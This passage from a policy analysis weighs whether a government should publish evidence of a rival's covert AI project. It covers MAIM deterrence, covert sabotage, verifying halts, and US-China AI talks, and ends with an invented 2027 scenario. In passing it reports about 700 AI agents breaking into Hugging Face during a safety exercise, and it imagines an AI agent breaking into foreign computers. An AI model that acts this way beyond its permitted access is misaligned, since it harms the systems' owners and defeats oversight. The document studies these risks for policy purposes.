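None of the five exposures of a continuing activity (counting the cyber attributions as one) led the discloser to use force against it within the next few months. Five cases are too few to show that exposure rarely leads to force. Even if 45 percent of all exposures led to force, a random sample of five would include no such case about one time in 20. These five are also not a random sample. They became famous or left good records, and the United States was the sole or joint discloser in every one.

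In most of them, force was also far too dangerous to be a serious choice. Attacking the brigade would have meant killing Soviet soldiers, and bombing Russia over a cruise missile or China over a suspected test would have been reckless. In the running example, these governments would lose well over 70 by acting, so we would expect them to hold back even if the commitment argument is right. The argument can be tested only on governments in the middle band. The United States may have been in that band with the Syrian reactor, since Bush's top general told him that destroying it would not be much of a military challenge. But the United States published nothing until the reactor had been destroyed.

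The governments that most feared being committed to act may have kept quiet, in which case they don't appear among the past cases. The public record is also incomplete for governments that did disclose what they knew. While Obama was pressing for sanctions over Fordow, American and Israeli operatives were reportedly using a computer worm, later called Stuxnet, to sabotage centrifuges at another Iranian plant. Anyone judging his response from public statements in early 2010 would have missed the sabotage.

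## Whether a covert AI project changes the answer

None of these exposures concerned AI, and whether they are a good guide to a covert AI project is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja write about detecting and sabotaging such a project, as does Jason Ross Arnold, who criticized MAIM in AI Frontiers, but none of them discusses publishing evidence of it. The claims below about how voters, allies and an exposed state would react are therefore inferences from research on missiles, chemical weapons and wars. The claims about observing AI progress, red lines and sabotage come mainly from writers on AI.

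### Showing that the rival has stopped

A halt to an AI project would leave much less to photograph than the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, when American planes photographed missiles on the decks of departing ships. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centers needed for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, so a satellite may well find the building. But it is much harder to tell from above whether the chips inside are being used to train the model that caused the alarm or to answer customers' questions. The rival can also copy a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere.

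Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. For example, he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost considerably less than competing American models. So a project that a government exposed because of its size might shrink and still advance.

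A false accusation leads to the same difficulty. Arnold imagines American officials watching China stockpile chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when in fact China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. If Washington published that conclusion, Beijing would have no project to stop and could not easily prove that none existed.

In the running example, exposure was better than silence if it had more than a 1/6 chance of stopping the rival. That assumed the discloser could see whether the rival had stopped. Suppose instead that the discloser can verify only half of all halts, and attacks whenever it has no proof of one. If p is the chance that the rival stops, the chance of avoiding an attack is only p/2. The discloser's expected loss is 60 × (1 − p/2), which is less than 50 only if p is greater than 1/3, twice the earlier threshold.

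Without proof, the discloser could also hold off and accept the criticism. It would then lose 20 if the rival had secretly stopped and 70 if the rival had not. The table gives the chance of success that exposure needs under each policy.

| Share of halts the discloser can verify | If it attacks without proof of a halt | If it holds off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 29% |
| Half | 33% | 33% |
| A quarter | 67% | 36% |
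| None | Never worthwhile | 40% |

If the discloser can verify fewer than half of all halts, it does better by holding off on action. This weakens the argument that exposure commits it to act, since it may reasonably hope that the rival has stopped. But a rival that expects this can fake a halt by switching off some lights and moving some trucks. Poor verification therefore gives the rival less reason to stop, and exposure needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile.

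Difficulty verifying a halt weakens private pressure less than it weakens exposure, because a government applying pressure privately does not have to prove anything to voters. In the earlier comparison, where private pressure worked 30 percent of the time, exposure needed a 42 percent chance of success to be the better choice. That threshold rises to 58 percent if the government can verify only half of all halts.

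Inspectors could narrow the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja see promise in early work on AI-assisted inspections and on verifying where chips are. Both would be easier with the rival's cooperation, which may be harder to get just after the government has publicly accused it.

### Sabotage after exposure

MAIM's proponents favor covert cyberattacks partly because such attacks cause little diplomatic fallout. A government that exposes a rival's project loses much of this advantage, because it will be the obvious suspect if something later goes wrong at the site. The rival might even blame it for an accident, since long training runs also fail for ordinary reasons.

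Suppose that 15 of the 60 the government loses by acting is diplomatic damage, which it would avoid if nobody could tell who was responsible. A silent government could then sabotage the program at a loss of 45, which is less than the 50 it would lose by leaving the program alone, so it would act even without exposure. Exposing the program would raise the loss from sabotage to 60, so exposure is worthwhile only if it has at least a 25 percent chance of stopping the rival. This assumes that covert sabotage would end the program. If sabotage only delayed it, as MIRI expects, silence would look less attractive.

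Exposure also makes it harder for the exposed state's leaders to play down an attack. After the Israeli strike, Assad could deny that a reactor had existed, which would have been much harder if Washington had already published the photographs. Leaders whose AI project had been in the news for a month would likewise find it much harder to deny the project's existence after an unexplained fire.

But suspicion could help the exposing government at home. Voters who believe their government caused the fire may stop accusing it of passivity, even if officials refuse to comment. That would reduce the political penalty for inaction, but the same rumor would anger people in the exposed state.

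### How much time diplomacy has

A government that exposed a covert AI project might have less time to act than governments had in earlier cases. Kennedy took six days to choose a response to the missiles in Cuba. The Security Council took almost nine months to impose new sanctions after the exposure of Fordow, and Washington pressed Moscow for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

How long the exposing government would have to act is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an intelligence recursion, their name for fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Days or weeks would leave almost no time for diplomacy after the line is crossed. Months to years would leave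 time for a private approach, but perhaps not for a slow campaign of sanctions.

A government that exposed the project before AI systems took over the research would have more time for diplomacy. But it would be asking the public to worry about something the rival had not yet done, so voters might not punish it much for failing to act.

Rapid progress can also raise the loss from leaving the program alone, which has stayed at 50 so far. Suppose this loss grows by 1 a week. After ten weeks it passes 60, and the government attacks even if it has published nothing. If it has published, the inaction cost adds another 2 a week, and it attacks after a little over three weeks. The government would have attacked anyway, but exposure makes it attack almost seven weeks sooner.

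Whether exposure would commit a government to act depends partly on how dangerous officials already think the project is. A government will act whether or not it has told anyone if it sees the project as a threat to its existence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and can strike without intolerable consequences. Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. If they are right, the government may see little harm in leaving the project alone, and public pressure could matter more.

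The doubters have some historical support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### An accusation without a treaty

No general treaty bans building superintelligence or fully automating AI research, so a government that exposed such a project could not cite a comparable agreement to those Washington cited over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Russian cruise missile. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Either country could run a secret AI laboratory without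 breaking these two understandings.

The second is also hard to enforce. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

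The exposed state could also point to AI labs in the accusing country. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on what automated research could achieve. A Chinese spokesman answering an American accusation could cite those passages. He could add that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Trump called the United States the proud world leader in superintelligence.

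This reply could be useful even if it didn't persuade Americans. Allies reluctant to impose sanctions could cite it, and the exposed state's leaders could tell their own public that the demand was hypocritical, making it more politically damaging for them to yield. The exposing government's best answer would be that its companies work more openly. That is true of much of what they sell, but less true of the models they keep for their own research.

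Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that a government threatening to sabotage it is acting in self-defense rather than as the aggressor. They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

### What a government might feel bound to do

Sabotage is the only response in the running example that ends the program, and the MAIM debate is mostly about whether threatening it would work. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and his colleagues object that a rival loses its project whether it stops or is attacked, so even a credible threat might not deter it. In the earlier calculation, the rival lost 80 in an attack. If it lost only the project's gains, an attack would leave it at zero, and stopping would leave it at zero at best, or lower if people saw it yield. The rival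 would then carry on however likely the attack was, and neither exposure nor a private warning would stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined rival. If other states tie the threat of sabotage to the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones, and if it protects itself against attack, it has fewer resources left for research. This suggests that the exposing government could demand less than a complete halt, such as that people keep directing the research. The rival could accept that without giving up its project, but outsiders would find it even harder to verify than a shutdown.

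Chip controls are easier to impose, and the public can see them. But Washington has already used many of them without exposing a secret project, so it has less left to threaten if it does expose one. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H200 was still the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under license, but Bessent said there were few orders. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China.

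New controls could still hurt a hidden project that depends on smuggled chips or rented foreign computers. Beijing called the existing controls economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments were also approaching a January deadline in their trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Sanctions over a secret AI project would therefore become part of a trade dispute in which each side already had grievances.

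Voters might also accept a faster program at home as an answer to the rival's. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and publishing evidence of a secret Chinese project would make his argument more persuasive. If spending 8 on such a program satisfies voters, the government loses 58, slightly less than by acting, and the rival's project continues.

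Exposing a rival's covert AI project may be most likely to commit a government to speeding up its own AI work, though no experiment has tested this. A leader who has warned the country that a rival is close to decisive AI will struggle to slow down his own laboratories, or to persuade the rival to stop while he is speeding up. The public would see a determined response, but the danger that MAIM is meant to reduce would grow.

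Talks commit a government to the least action. They require few resources and can begin quickly, but the government's opponents would compare its response with its warning, as Carter's opponents did when he accepted assurances about the Soviet brigade. A government that wanted only talks would do better to play down the danger, and then it might not need to expose the program.

### What governments need to know, and what publics need to know

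MAIM's proponents want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so that each government knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders. They describe setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

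Arnold replies that a government also has to know what its rival is doing. He thinks AI work is spread over too many laboratories and sites for intelligence services to follow it all, and that a breakthrough could come before they noticed. A rival might also deliberately understate its progress. And files stolen to measure a rival's progress may contain secrets that help the spying country overtake it, so the spying that MAIM relies on could look like an attempt to win the race.

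These problems could lead to an attack even if both governments prefer to wait. In Arnold's account, each side has a reason to strike first because it fears that the other will strike if it believes a breakthrough is near. He wants governments to track more signs of progress and set clear thresholds for action.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that their proposals would reduce the risk, because states under threat of sabotage would have a motive to accept inspections. This is a fair defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the problem, but it does not help a government that has to decide next month whether its evidence of a hidden project is good enough to publish.

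Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the complaint about unclear red lines by saying that fully automated AI research is already a usable line and that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals, for example, have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a threshold as vague as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be useless, and they want governments to clarify their lines in continuing talks.

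The power grid example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a rival might leave the grid alone for many reasons. But their broader point seems right for two governments that talk regularly. Officials can explain in private what would alarm them, change their minds as the technology changes and let small matters pass. A vague public warning is harder to manage. After Carter called the status quo in Cuba unacceptable, his opponents could define for themselves what had to change.

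MAIM therefore requires shared knowledge among governments. Two governments can create it privately if one shows the other what it has found and says what it is prepared to do. Publication also informs voters, legislators and the press, who can punish the disclosing government for inaction but do little to help the governments understand each other. It may even harm that understanding if the exposed state cannot tell which statements are meant for it and which are meant for the discloser's voters.

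Private talks leave out other governments with an interest, including any that fear the rival could lose control of its AI. The disclosing government could brief them in confidence, as the Biden administration did before Russia invaded Ukraine, though each briefing makes a leak more likely.

If a government bombed a rival's data center, it would eventually have to tell the public about the covert AI project, because the attack would be difficult to justify without releasing some of the evidence. But it could release the evidence afterwards, as Washington did with the Syrian reactor.

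### The US–China dialogue as a private route

The United States and China have had trouble discussing AI even in private. They held their first high-level talks on its dangers in 2023 and sent delegations to Switzerland the next year. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026) reports that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A private accusation about a secret project would meet the same suspicion.

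Both governments became more interested in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September they held the first round of a new AI dialogue, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. They then announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI".

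Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week and promised more cooperation on AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round and were preparing it within their trade consultations.

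The incident channel was still mostly an intention in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

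Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the agenda, calls for agreement on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. A rule on failure to report would come closest to covering a hidden project, since a government that conceals a laboratory will probably conceal its accidents too.

But the channel is for incidents, and a secret project that is going to plan isn't an incident. Experts told VOA they expected the channel to handle problems like an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers or a cyberattack accidentally shutting down a hospital. If Washington used it to accuse Beijing of running a secret program, Chinese officials might conclude that the channel was the trap Sullivan described and stop answering. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it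 protects sensitive information.

The broader dialogue is better suited to private pressure, although trade officials lead it and the evidence would come from spies. A military channel might also work. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two countries' defense officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and their leaders were about to meet for the fourth time that year. An envoy could take the accusation to Xi, as Burns took one to Putin, and officials in the dialogue could work out a rule for both countries.

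### A hypothetical discovery in February 2027

In this invented case, American analysts conclude on February 1, 2027, that a Chinese military institute is training a very large model at an undeclared site and could hand its research over to AI systems by October. The losses are the same as in the running example, and the loss from inaction after publication grows by 2 a week for ten weeks.

In one version, the president publishes the evidence on February 15 and asks for inspections but makes no threats. Beijing replies the next day that the site is for weather forecasting, and quotes American executives on their plans for automated research. When asked what he will do, the president says all options remain open. On March 1 he tightens chip controls again. Senators welcome the step but call it inadequate, and Beijing suspends the AI dialogue.

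On March 22, five weeks after publication, doing nothing about a continuing program becomes as damaging as attacking it. The president waits because he still hopes Beijing will yield. In mid-April the site's electricity use drops by half. His analysts cannot tell whether the project has stopped, moved or merely finished a stage of training, and Beijing insists the project never existed.

By April 26 the penalty for inaction has reached its maximum of 20. The expected loss from doing nothing is now 20 plus 50 times the chance that the work is continuing, so attacking has the smaller expected loss only if the chance that the work has stopped is below one in five. In May the analysts put that chance at one in four, and the president holds off. In June an intercept suggests that the institute has moved its chips to another province. The analysts lower their estimate to one in ten, and the president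 orders a cyberattack on the new site. Beijing blames Washington within hours. On August 1 nobody outside China knows whether the attack interrupted the work he had exposed or a different project.

In the other version, he sends an envoy to Beijing on February 15 with part of the evidence. The envoy asks for an assurance that people will keep directing the institute's research, and offers the same assurance about American laboratories. Chinese officials deny that the project exists. But at a round of the dialogue in March they suggest, without mentioning the institute, that each country notify the other before it begins fully automated AI research.

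The site's electricity use drops in April, as before. The analysts are just as unsure, but no voter is waiting for an answer. The president would lose at most 50 by doing nothing, so he has no reason to accept a loss of 60, and Beijing may have guessed this. He asks to send technicians to the site. Chinese officials say they will consider the request, but they still have not decided by June.

On June 7 a newspaper reports that the government has known about the site since February. The president now has to answer the questions he avoided in February and a new one about his four months of silence. The institute has meanwhile spread its equipment over several sites, and attacking it would mean a loss of 75. He prefers to accept the program and the criticism, which would mean a loss of 70. In late July the two governments agree on the notification rule, which does not provide for inspections.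 On August 1 officials in both capitals are calling the agreement a success, and American analysts are still trying to find all of the institute's chips.
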